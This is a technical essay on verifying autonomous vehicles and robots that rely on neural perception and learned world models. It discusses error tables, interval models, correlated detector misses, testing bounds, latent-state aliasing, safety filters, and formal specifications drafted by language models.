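An average error rate can hide large differences between lighting conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each condition and computed the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 time steps. They assumed that the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, with a probability of at least 0.9, and took the worst case for the rest.

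| Lighting in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

Using the single table treats the lighting as if it were chosen at random at each time step, which doesn't happen on a real taxiway. The result is ten times too high for a bright day and only a little more than half the correct value for a dark one.

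To combine stretches, the method summarises each one by a matrix A and a list b. A gives the probability of getting from each starting state to each final state without a failure, and b gives the probability of failure from each starting state. For two stretches in a row, the failure probabilities are

b₁ + A₁b₂,

because the aircraft either fails in the first stretch or survives it and fails in the second. The summaries only have to be computed once, after which an engineer can put together any sequence of conditions in very little time.

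The sequence of stretches is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any order. Suppose that some condition on where the aircraft starts guarantees a failure probability of at most ε in every type of stretch, and that the condition holds again at the end of the stretch. Then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright stretches alone, ε can be as low as 0.01, which gives at most 9.6% over ten stretches. For arbitrary mixtures of bright and dark stretches, they used 0.306, which gives at most 52% over two. They advise treating the absolute figures with caution because the models are so simplified.

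An expert still has to decide which conditions get their own table. This study separates bright from dark but not wet from dry, and because readers can see that choice, they can dispute it more easily than if the study had used a single pooled table.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

A measured rate can be wrong even if the images are perfectly representative. Cleaveland and colleagues, whose simulated car supplied the equations for the emergency brake, address two reasons. A finite number of images gives only an estimate of the true rate, and the rate also varies within each state of the model. If the model treats all distances from 40 to 50 metres alike, the average detection rate for that segment will be too high for a car at 50 metres.

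Their solution is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The verifier computes the lowest and highest probability of safety across all values in these ranges.

To find the ranges, the engineer first computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for each segment of road. The probability that this standard interval contains the true rate is at least its stated confidence level. To be 95% confident about all segments at once, the engineer divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. With 50 segments, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.9%.

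The second step widens the intervals to allow for changes in the detection rate within a segment. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the whole data set, which gives a smooth S-shaped curve of detection rate against distance. The difference between the highest and lowest points of the curve within a segment is δ, and the interval [p₁, p₂] becomes [p₁ − δ, p₂ + δ].

Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in 900 of 1,000 images taken between 40 and 50 metres. The 99.9% interval is about 0.87 to 0.93. If the curve falls from 0.93 to 0.86 over the segment, δ is 0.07 and the range widens to 0.80 to 1. Shorter segments would reduce δ, but each would contain fewer images, which would widen the statistical interval.

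By the theorem, the true probability of safety lies between the verifier's lowest and highest values, with the chosen confidence, if the model of the car's motion and control is conservative and δ is at least as large as the true change in the detection rate within each segment. In practice, according to a footnote, the second condition means that the true rates follow some curve the regression can fit. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their experiments, and leave the theory for later. A detector that does badly only around 45 metres would violate the condition, because an S-shaped curve cannot dip in the middle. The guarantee is therefore "provably conservative" only if an assumption about the shape of a curve is true, and most readers of a certificate would never learn of that assumption.

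The first experiments used an artificial detector with known true detection rates of 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 metres and 95% at 5 metres. The team then used the YOLO11 network in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They measured detection rates in 500 runs at a steady 6 metres per second. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and braked automatically, and it crashed in 330 of them. The table shows whether the computed range contained the safety probability observed in such runs.

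| Model of the detector | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Single measured rates | only with very short segments | never |
| Statistical intervals, not widened | only with very short segments | only with short segments |
| Intervals from the regression curve alone | close to the result from the true rates | not with short segments |
| Widened intervals | always | always |

The regression curve did well on the artificial detector because that detector's rates followed a curve of exactly that form. It was less reliable with a real network. The failure of single measured rates matters most, because earlier studies had built their models from them.

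The success of the widened intervals is good evidence that both corrections are needed, but weaker evidence that the method can certify a safe car. A car that crashes two times out of three is very different from one that crashes once in a million approaches, and the ranges were quite wide when the segments were long.

### Three misses in a row

On a dry road, the car with the emergency brake stops in time if the detector fires at 60, 50 or 40 metres. Suppose tests show that it misses 5% of pedestrians at each distance. The verifier multiplies the three rates:

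0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

This is correct only if the misses are independent. If they always coincide, as they might for a pedestrian in a dark coat, the car fails to stop for 1 pedestrian in 20. The error table is the same in both cases because it counts single images and doesn't record how the misses are grouped.

Most real detectors are probably somewhere in between. Let r be the probability that a miss follows a miss. The car then fails with probability 0.05 × r²:

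| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Failures |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1 in 8,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 320 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 |
| 100% (always together) | 1 in 20 |

The car meets a requirement of at most one failure in a hundred as long as r is below about 45%.

Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, treats errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car as dependent, because the surface stays the same from one image to the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) expects an overestimate of distance in one frame to make another overestimate more likely in the next. It calls independence the best case one can hope for and recommends assuming positive dependence unless there are strong arguments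 against it.

The assumption that misses are independent matters more as the run of misses gets longer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching another that has stopped. The moving car's software keeps tracking an object through brief gaps in detection and loses it only after nine consecutive misses. Five more misses lead to a crash. If each miss had an independent probability of 5%, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about 6 in 10 billion billion. A model with a single miss rate would produce this number, which nobody should believe.

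In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) used simulation to study how repeated misses affect driving. They replaced the perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with artificial errors that switched between "seen" and "not seen", and varied how long each state lasted. The car had to follow another vehicle to a red light. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even when it detected the other vehicle quite rarely. An error table records the average rate but not the length of the gaps.

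The independence assumption in the braking model is implicit. It comes from the state, which doesn't record that the detector has just missed someone, or why. The code would have something like "0.95: brake on; 0.05: brake off" at 60 metres and a similar line for 50 metres, but no line stating the assumption.

Even a careful reviewer could overlook this in the taxiing study, because the study discusses two other kinds of independence. A footnote states that the model treats position and heading errors as independent of each other and explains how to avoid this. The section on assumptions requires the test images to be independent samples. Neither passage covers successive images in the same run, although the code draws a new error at every step.

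The guard in that study depends on the same assumption. It rejects 18% of images, so the chance of ten rejections in a row in the model is about 3 in 100 million. The paper presents the low probability of a handover as a sign that the mechanism works well. But if the guard rejects an image because the sun is shining into the lens, it will probably reject the next nine too.

Interval models don't solve this problem. If the miss rate in the braking example could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, the worst case for three independent misses is 0.06³, or about 1 in 4,600, still far below 1 in 20. In their proof, Cleaveland and colleagues assign each state of the car a detection probability and apply it independently at each step, so their theorem covers uncertainty about the rate but not any tendency of misses to repeat.

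An engineer can restore the missing memory by adding a variable for whether the detector missed at the last look, with r as a separate entry in the table. Another way is to choose a lasting condition, such as the pedestrian's clothing, once per approach, much as Watson and colleagues fix the lighting for a whole stretch. Either way, a reviewer has a number to question and change, but the engineer needs recordings of whole approaches and has to divide them among more states.

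### How much testing can establish

Suppose the engineers test the brake in n approaches, each with a different pedestrian, and it never fails. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

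p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred approaches without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the same reasoning. Its usual two-sided form reserves half of the 5% for the lower end, so the upper bound after n approaches without a failure is about 3.7/n.

To establish a failure rate of 1 in 8,000 directly, the engineers would need about 24,000 approaches without a failure. With an error table, they seem to need only 240 images. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all 80 images at each of the three distances, the engineers can be 95% confident that all three miss rates are below 5%. The verifier multiplies the three 5% bounds and returns 1 in 8,000.

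This hundredfold reduction comes entirely from the independence assumption. Without it, the same 240 images support a bound of only 1 in 20 on the chance of three misses in a row, because three misses can't be more likely than one. This weaker bound holds however strongly the misses are linked.

The formula also requires the n trials to be independent, which makes it easy to overestimate n. The 500 measuring runs in CARLA, each roughly 210 metres long, produced 181,000 images. If the images are spread evenly, there are about 4,300 for every 5 metres of road, or around nine from each run. Cleaveland and colleagues compute their intervals as if each image were an independent trial. If the nine images from a run nearly always agree, the number of independent trials is closer to 500, and the bound after an error-free record would be 0.6% instead of 0.07%.

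The bound is also useful for entries of zero. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. From these data we can conclude only that its rate is probably below 3/2,101, or 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for their results, and explain in an appendix that, strictly, the calculation should include errors with a count of zero. After a smaller test showed that including these errors made very little difference, they left them out because the calculation became too slow. Even without them, the software could not get beyond a very short horizon within two hours.

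### Boundaries, data and confidence

The engineer who builds the table also sets the boundaries between states. TaxiNet's position estimates are off by 1.2 metres on average, and the strips are 3.2 metres wide. An estimate that is off by 10 centimetres counts as an error if it crosses a boundary, but one that is off by 3 metres does not if it falls in the right strip.

The choice of boundaries between regions can change the verdict. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses an interval model to verify a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier. For the same agent, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 when the area was divided into squares with sides of 1 unit, and 0.9998 with sides of 0.5 units. Both figures are lower bounds, so they don't contradict each other, but a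 regulator who saw only the first would reject the system. Conversely, an engineer who tries many grids on the same data and reports the best result will overstate the confidence.

The choice of images is harder to examine. Someone has to judge whether the images resemble the conditions in which the system will operate, in addition to deciding what their labels mean, as with any classifier. Peper and colleagues try to measure the resemblance by collecting new data where the system will be used and computing the probability that the error rates there fall within the original model's intervals.

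In their simulated task, the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on fresh data, and ten environments with large shifts in the sensor error all scored 0. They left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether those environments still fitted the model. The overall score is the median over all states, which they preferred to the minimum because states with little data gave misleadingly low values. A median can be high even if the model is badly wrong in a few states, and for a car those could be the ones just before a collision. The test is still better than relying on an engineer's assurance that the data are representative, provided that someone has collected data from the new environment.

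The confidence level is the easiest of these choices to see and change, but it is also easy to misread. "A failure rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence" contains two probabilities. The 1% is a limit on how often the car fails, and the 95% is how often this method of collecting data and computing a bound gives a correct one. A higher confidence level widens the intervals, which lowers the guaranteed probability of safety. Peper and colleagues plot this trade-off for confidence levels from 70% to 99.9%. A company could improve its headline safety figure by choosing a lower confidence level, without changing the car.

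## Neural networks as the model of how the world changes

In the braking and taxiing studies, a network estimated the positions of things, and hand-written equations predicted how those positions would change. Nobody has such equations for a pedestrian who may step off the kerb, or for sweets sliding in an open bag. In these cases, engineers increasingly train a network on recordings to predict what happens next, and use that network as the world model.

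### From recordings to a finite model

A learned world model usually has two parts. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state z, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. None of these numbers has to represent a distance or a speed. A transition network takes z and an action and predicts the next latent state. The recordings supply an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. Training adjusts both networks until the prediction from the first observation is close to the encoding of the second.

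A standard model checker can't analyse the neural network directly, because its latent states vary continuously. Engineers can turn it into a finite Markov decision process by dividing the latent states into cells, for example by clustering similar states, and the actions into bins. For each combination of cell and bin, they count how often the next state falls into each cell and use the frequencies as transition probabilities. They also mark the cells that count as failures. The verifier then works backwards from those cells, as it does with a model written by hand.

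Researchers can also train the finite model directly. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021), by Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez, trains an encoder together with an abstract model and a simplified copy of an existing control policy. The training score rises when the abstract states contain enough information to recover the real next state, the reward and the action that the original policy took. It falls when the abstract model's prediction differs from the abstract state that the encoder assigns after receiving the next observation. The balance between these two parts of the score determines what information the abstract states keep.

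### What the groups decide

Suppose one cell contains 100 recordings of a pedestrian at the kerb. Ninety of the pedestrians are watching the car, and none of them steps out. Ten are looking at their phones, and five of them step out. The finite model then gives everyone in the cell a 5% chance of stepping out, which is ten times too low for pedestrians looking at their phones and too high for those watching the car.

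An engineer who notices this can split the cell if the latent state contains some trace of the phone. If the encoder has dropped it, the two kinds of pedestrian have the same latent state and no later step can separate them. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this state aliasing and reports that there is little direct research on how much such compression reduces safety.

Merging two states is harmless if they are bisimilar, meaning that every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the video game Asteroids, where the colours of the asteroids vary at random and don't affect play.

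The condition depends on the reward, and therefore on what the designer decided to count. If only collisions with people count, a street with a dog in it may be equivalent to an empty one. The condition also depends on the rest of the system. The colour of a pedestrian's coat does not affect how she walks, so a model of her movement can safely ignore it unless the system also includes a detector that misses dark coats.

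In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured the harm caused by bad merging. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a single block at a random position. The block appears in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. They trained a world model on this without safety labels. A safety filter then relied on the model's latent states to check each proposed action, and braked if the action looked dangerous.

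The encoder had discarded the block's position. The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. Both scenes of every pair fell into the same cell. The filter blocked the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116.

To measure the problem on ordinary data, Mootz and colleagues define overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. With 100 cells, the overlap was 96 to 97% for the world model's latent states and 44 to 46% for those from a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. With 200 cells, these figures fell to 84 to 86% and 37%, so the overlap also depends on the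 number of cells, but the gap between the encoders remains.

The filters they finally tested could distinguish states within a cell, and the team set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of hazards.

| Source of the latent states | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels added to its training | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
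| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters have the same guarantee of about 2%, and all three roughly meet it. But the filter on the plain world model lets through 15% of the hazards that the block causes, which a reader could not tell from the guarantee. The figures come from one maze and one world model, and the guarantee covers the random actions in the recordings, not the actions a planner would choose.

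The training objective only required good predictions of the next latent state, which an encoder can make while leaving out a great deal. The encoder could therefore omit the block without anyone on the team deciding that it was unimportant. This is an odd case of tacit judgment because it affects the verdict, yet a reviewer has no one to ask about it.

At least one larger plan for safe AI would probably also rely on learned components. In an online discussion of his research plan, David Dalrymple agreed with a commenter that verifying real systems means grouping a continuum of states into finitely many, and he expected the groupings to be "mostly if not entirely learned". The commenter worried that the result would then depend on the quality of the groupings. Dalrymple replied that the bounds can still be sound, and suggested interval models. If the groupings are poor, the bound will be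 too loose to justify using the system, and the system will stay contained.

This is a good answer as long as the groups are based on a trusted model. A network can propose how to divide the road into segments, and a verifier can use the equations of motion to check that the result is a conservative over-approximation. If the motion model is also a network, the same check shows only that the groups are faithful to that network.

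### From prediction errors to a wrong verdict

Every learned model makes some errors, and it would be useful to know how far they can shift the verifier's result. Gelada and colleagues prove a bound on this. Let Q(s, a) be the true value of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. It is the expected sum of all future rewards, with each step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ, a number slightly below 1. Let Q̄ be the value that the learned model gives. Then

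|Q − Q̄| ≤ (L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ).

L_R is the largest error in the predicted reward. L_P is the largest distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the real one. If the outcome is random, this distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. K is the most that the model's value can change per unit of distance between latent states.

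The formula adds up the errors from each time step. In a single step, the model gets the reward wrong by at most L_R and predicts a next state at most L_P from the correct one, which changes the value by at most K · L_P, discounted by γ. The same errors can occur at every later step, so the steps have weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose a collision counts as a reward of 1 and ends the run. The value is then the probability of a collision, with later collisions counting a little less. If γ = 0.99, K = 1, L_P = 0.001, and the rewards have no error, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.099. If the model puts the risk of a collision at 0.5%, the true risk could be more than 10%, so the engineers can't show that the car meets a limit of 1%. To show that, they would have to reduce L_P to about 0.00005.

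Assuming K = 1 is also generous. In the dry-road braking example, the car needs 30 metres to stop and must have more than 5 metres to spare, so it keeps the rule if it starts braking at 35.1 metres and breaks it at 34.9. The value jumps from 0 to 1 within 20 centimetres, so K is at least 5 per metre, and it has no upper limit if the system has no noise. Gelada and colleagues describe the same kind of jump in the video game Pong, where the paddle either reaches the ball or doesn't. They guarantee a finite K by assuming that no single step drives nearby states too far apart, which they call a relatively strong assumption.

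L_R and L_P are the worst errors over all states and actions, which nobody can measure for a system that works from camera images. A second version of the bound uses average errors instead and holds for the states and actions that the policy produces in the long run (its stationary distribution). An engineer who measures a model's errors on recordings of human drivers and then uses the model to verify a different driver doesn't have this guarantee.

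The second version limits the average error in the value, but according to a footnote, the values may be inaccurate in states the policy rarely visits. Suppose the average error is at most 0.001, and one dangerous situation makes up a thousandth of the policy's time steps. If all the error occurred in that situation, the error there could be as high as 0.001 / 0.001 = 1, and the model could predict perfect safety where a collision is certain. A careful driver spends very little time close to a collision, so the better the policy is, the less informative the average is about those moments.

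Optimisation makes gaps in a model's training data more dangerous, because a planner that searches for the best predicted outcome tends to choose actions whose risks are missing from the data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange's 2026 proposal, describes a delivery robot that has learned to navigate a warehouse mostly in the main corridor. The robot identifies a quick route through a shortcut it has rarely used, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contain no forklifts there.

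Delgrange criticises current estimates of abstraction error because they often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored world. In his proposal, the verifier's certificate covers both whether the policy satisfies the specification in the model and how good an abstraction the model is. The agent updates the error estimates as it collects data, and these estimates limit how far ahead the agent may plan. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until there was evidence about it.

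The second half of that certificate would help a reviewer considerably, because it would give them a figure for the learned model's quality at a particular place on the map, which they could then question. But this is a research agenda without experiments, and the hard part is estimating the error on a route with hardly any data.

### A thousand steps

Dalrymple and colleagues use a simpler calculation in a footnote. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved that a policy is safe in the model for n steps. The policy should then be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The middle column below shows this bound for n = 1,000, a little over eight minutes of driving in half-second steps.

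| Error per step (ε) | (1 − ε)ⁿ | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If a model predicts each step correctly 999 times out of 1,000, confidence falls to 37% after eight minutes, or about 1,000 steps. This figure is a lower bound, since many wrong predictions have no consequences. To reach 99.9%, the error rate per step has to fall to one in a million.

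The formula holds if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the share of steps at which the model is wrong, the guarantee can be weaker. In the extreme case, which the right-hand column covers, every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, each time at a different step. It is better here for errors to cluster in a few runs, because the other runs then contain none. Clustering was worse for the pedestrian detector, because an accident required several misses in a row.

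Under the 3/n rule, engineers who want 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million need about three million independent predictions without an error. At one prediction every half-second, that would take about 17 days of continuous driving. In practice it takes much more, because successive half-seconds of the same drive are far from independent.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. A network that predicts a pedestrian's position will nearly always be a few centimetres out. The model could instead predict a region and count as correct whenever the pedestrian stays inside it. A larger region makes errors rarer, but it leaves the car less room and makes the proof harder. The choice of region is easy to state and change, so it can be an explicit assumption, as long as the certificate reports it alongside ε.

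### Safety filters on learned world models

Robotics researchers have built safety filters that rely entirely on a learned world model. These filters provide some of the best evidence on how learned dynamics behave when safety depends on them, but they don't produce a proof about the real world.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Their filter uses the world model to predict the latent state z′ that a proposed action would lead to, and overrides the action if the value V(z′) is too low. Leaving out a discount factor and any randomness, the value satisfies

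V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

Here ℓ is a learned classifier that returns a negative number for a failure and a positive one otherwise. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter from now on if it chooses the best possible actions, so a negative V means failure is inevitable. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

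The equation looks like the one a model checker solves, but a network approximates the solution. The filter's world model, classifier and value are therefore all learned, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal assurance. They note that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the training data.

The researchers decided what failure means. They labelled the images from 1,300 recordings by hand, and in the tests a single Skittle on the table counted as a violation, just as a whole bag did. In the simulated task, a block counts as fallen when it is within 1 radian (57 degrees) of the ground. A reviewer can dispute that threshold, but the boundary between a spill and no spill is defined only by the labels and what the classifier learned from them. *AnySafe* (2025), by a group that includes Nakamura and Bajcsy, lets the user define the failure at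 run time with an image. Someone who knows the situation can then make the choice, but a picture of a spill also shows a table and a bag, and the learned latent space determines which similarities to the picture count.

The filters work well in familiar conditions. On a simple driving task for which the exact answer is known, the learned filter kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting points, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the true state and equations. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad lifting policy, using demonstrations with a sealed bag. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 lifts on its own and in 4 with the filter, and in three of those 4 only one Skittle fell out.

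They then tested the filter in conditions absent from the world model's training data. The filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the pre-trained encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition network had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. If so, the failure is particularly awkward because the encoder gives no sign that anything is unusual.

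Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that a learned model's predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar states. They trained a model of a car on data in which it never entered a forbidden area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped out of the area to a safe place. A filter built on this model would classify driving in as harmless.

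Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the same next state and to treat strong disagreement among them as a failure that the system should avoid. They tested it on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

| | No filter | Plain filter | Filter that avoids disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 41% | 30% | 20% |
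| Succeeded safely | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Actions overridden | 0% | 7.2% | 37.7% |

The new filter halves the failures but overrides more than a third of the actions. Seo and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement on held-out recordings, which gives a statistical guarantee limiting how often the filter wrongly flags familiar situations. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the filter misses unfamiliar ones, because there were no examples of those to calibrate on.

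Agreement among the networks can also be misleading. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone in which a simulated car travels 1.5 times as fast as it did in the training data. Networks trained on the same data make the same mistake, so disagreement stayed low throughout the zone, and the earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter prevented the collision by comparing each prediction with what the camera shows next and becoming more cautious when they differ. Because this check happens at runtime, it can react only once the car is in the zone. It also compares latent states, so it would probably not help with something like the block in the maze, which the encoder removes from both the prediction and the observation.

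### Can a black box support a guarantee?

A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is only level 1 on the framework's scale of world models. When the framework paper came out, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, debated online whether a proof relative to such a model is worth having.

Greenblatt thought it very likely unworkable to build a readable world model that predicts as well as the AI system under test, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the specification, for the range of outputs the system might produce. For example, engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate.

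Greenblatt was not convinced that this makes the task much smaller, because the variables that matter for safety can depend on almost anything else. He also doubted that caution would help much. If a model couldn't distinguish safe code from code with a hidden vulnerability and assumed the worst, it would never allow anyone to run any code. He asked why a trained model that nobody can interpret should support any guarantee, and how anyone could use it to define harm.

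On harm, Skalse answered that engineers could train the network to directly predict whatever variables the definition of harm refers to. It would then be easy to check whether the model predicts harm in a given situation. He conceded that people might not trust such a model very much without some theoretical guarantee of its accuracy. He was thinking of cases where the true values of the variables are available during training and the system stays within the range of the training data.

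Skalse's example was a chess program that nobody should be able to beat within n moves. With human feedback, people look for ways to beat the program and train it on whatever they find, but a strategy that nobody tried might still beat it. Alternatively, engineers could train a network on the rules of chess, estimate how often it wrongly predicts the result of a move, and have a verifier prove that the program can't lose within n moves if the network's predictions are correct. They could also shut the program down if the network made a wrong prediction during a game. Skalse prefers this approach because the rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play, and therefore much easier to test.

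Skalse is right that this is more than human feedback can offer, since the verifier checks every reply and not only those a tester thought of. But the network's error rate is an average over positions, and an opponent can choose the positions. With about 35 legal moves at each turn, an opponent has around 1.5 million ways to play four moves against a fixed program. If the network is wrong about one position in a million, and the errors are spread evenly, there will probably be one or two lines of play where the proof relies on a false prediction. This hardly matters if the opponent moves at random, but it could matter a lot if the opponent searches for such a line. Skalse also notes that the chess program might end up exploiting the model's errors.

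Chess also doesn't raise Greenblatt's question about harm, because anyone who knows the rules can see checkmate on the board. Engineers can similarly record a pedestrian's position during training. But they can't record whether a near miss harmed her until somebody decides what counts as harm and labels the recordings, as Nakamura and colleagues did with the Skittles.

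## Specifications and model code written by language models

An engineer can describe harm in words and ask a language model for a formula, instead of labelling recordings of it. A language model can also write the world model as a short program. Both are text, so a specialist can read and dispute every name and number in them. The judgments that stay hidden are those that don't appear in the text, such as leaving out a clause, using a default that nobody asked for, or including no variable for some feature of the street.

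The process has four steps. An engineer states the intent in ordinary language, a language model drafts a formula or a program, people or other programs check the draft, and the verifier attempts a proof. Only the proof comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it takes the result of the first three steps as given.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Its simplest example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or dropping every number that occurs more than once (1, 3, 4). A human programmer who wasn't sure would ask. A language model typically implements the first reading, and nothing in its output shows that there was a second.

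### Four drafts of a braking rule

Suppose the engineer writes: "The car must brake for pedestrians and otherwise get on with its journey." The language model replies with

□ (detected → brake),

where "detected" is true when the camera network reports a pedestrian. This looks like the first half of the request. But like the earlier rule □ (pedestrian → brake), it is vacuously true of a car whose camera is off, and a car that stands in the garage with its brake on satisfies it too. The second half of the request has vanished.

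A second draft replaces "detected" with "person", which is true when the world model contains a pedestrian within 60 metres ahead, whether or not the camera has detected her. The car without a camera now fails, but the parked car still passes. The new rule, □ (person → brake), also rejects some safe cars that the old one accepted. On the dry road of the earlier example, a car that misses the pedestrian at 60 metres and brakes at 50 stops with 20 metres to spare, but it fails because its brake was off for half a second.

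The third draft concerns the outcome instead of the brake, and it adds a clause about progress:

□ (d > 5) ∧ □ (no person → ◇≤20 (moving ∨ person))

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ◇≤20 means "at some point in the next 20 steps" (ten seconds). If nobody is ahead, d counts as infinite. The second clause requires that whenever the road is clear, the car is moving within ten seconds unless a pedestrian appears first.

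| What the car does | Should it pass? | □ (detected → brake) | □ (person → brake) | Distance and progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 60 metres, stops, drives on when the road is clear | yes | passes | passes | passes |
| Misses the pedestrian at 60 metres, brakes at 50, stops, drives on later | yes | passes | fails | passes |
| Has its camera off and hits the pedestrian | no | passes | fails | fails |
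| Never moves and keeps its brake on | no | passes | passes | fails |

The third draft gets all four cases right, but it's still wrong. If the car has stopped at a crossing and a pedestrian walks past 2 metres from its bumper, d is below 5, so the stationary car has broken the rule. A fourth draft fixes this by using □ (moving → d > 5) as its first clause. Under this draft, a moving car still breaks the rule when somebody steps out 4 metres in front of it. That is correct only if the engineer wants the rule to cover collisions that no car could avoid, which the original sentence doesn't specify.

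### Too weak, too strong, or about something else

Let I be the set of behaviours that the engineer would accept, and F the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula. The formula is faithful if F and I are the same, too weak if F contains a behaviour outside I, and too strong if I contains a behaviour outside F. The rule □ (person → brake) is both too weak, because it allows the parked car, and too strong, because it excludes stopping safely after a late detection.

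A rule that is too weak is harder to notice than one that is too strong. If a rule is too strong, a safe car fails verification, and somebody will probably look into why. Nobody has a reason to look when an unsafe car passes because the rule is too weak. The proof won't reveal the mistake, because a weaker rule is easier to prove.

A formula can also describe what the code does instead of what the engineer asked for. Suppose a bug makes the car's controller wait to brake until the pedestrian is 30 metres away, which is too late. A language model that sees both the controller's code and the engineer's request may write a rule that requires braking at 30 metres. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such a specification "misled" in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*. The verifier will certify the faulty controller against this rule, which will look quite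 specific.

The literature uses "soundness" and "completeness" in two opposite ways. In Lahiri's usage, a sound specification never rejects correct behaviour, whereas *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses "sound" for a specification that never accepts incorrect behaviour.

### How to test a formula

The table of four cars is a test suite for a specification. It requires only descriptions of good and bad behaviour, so engineers can use it as soon as they have a draft specification, even if the system is unfinished. Agarwal and colleagues built a large version from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In each of their 581 tasks, a language model receives a problem in English and must write two formulas in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One formula defines the valid inputs, and the other defines the correct outputs for a given input.

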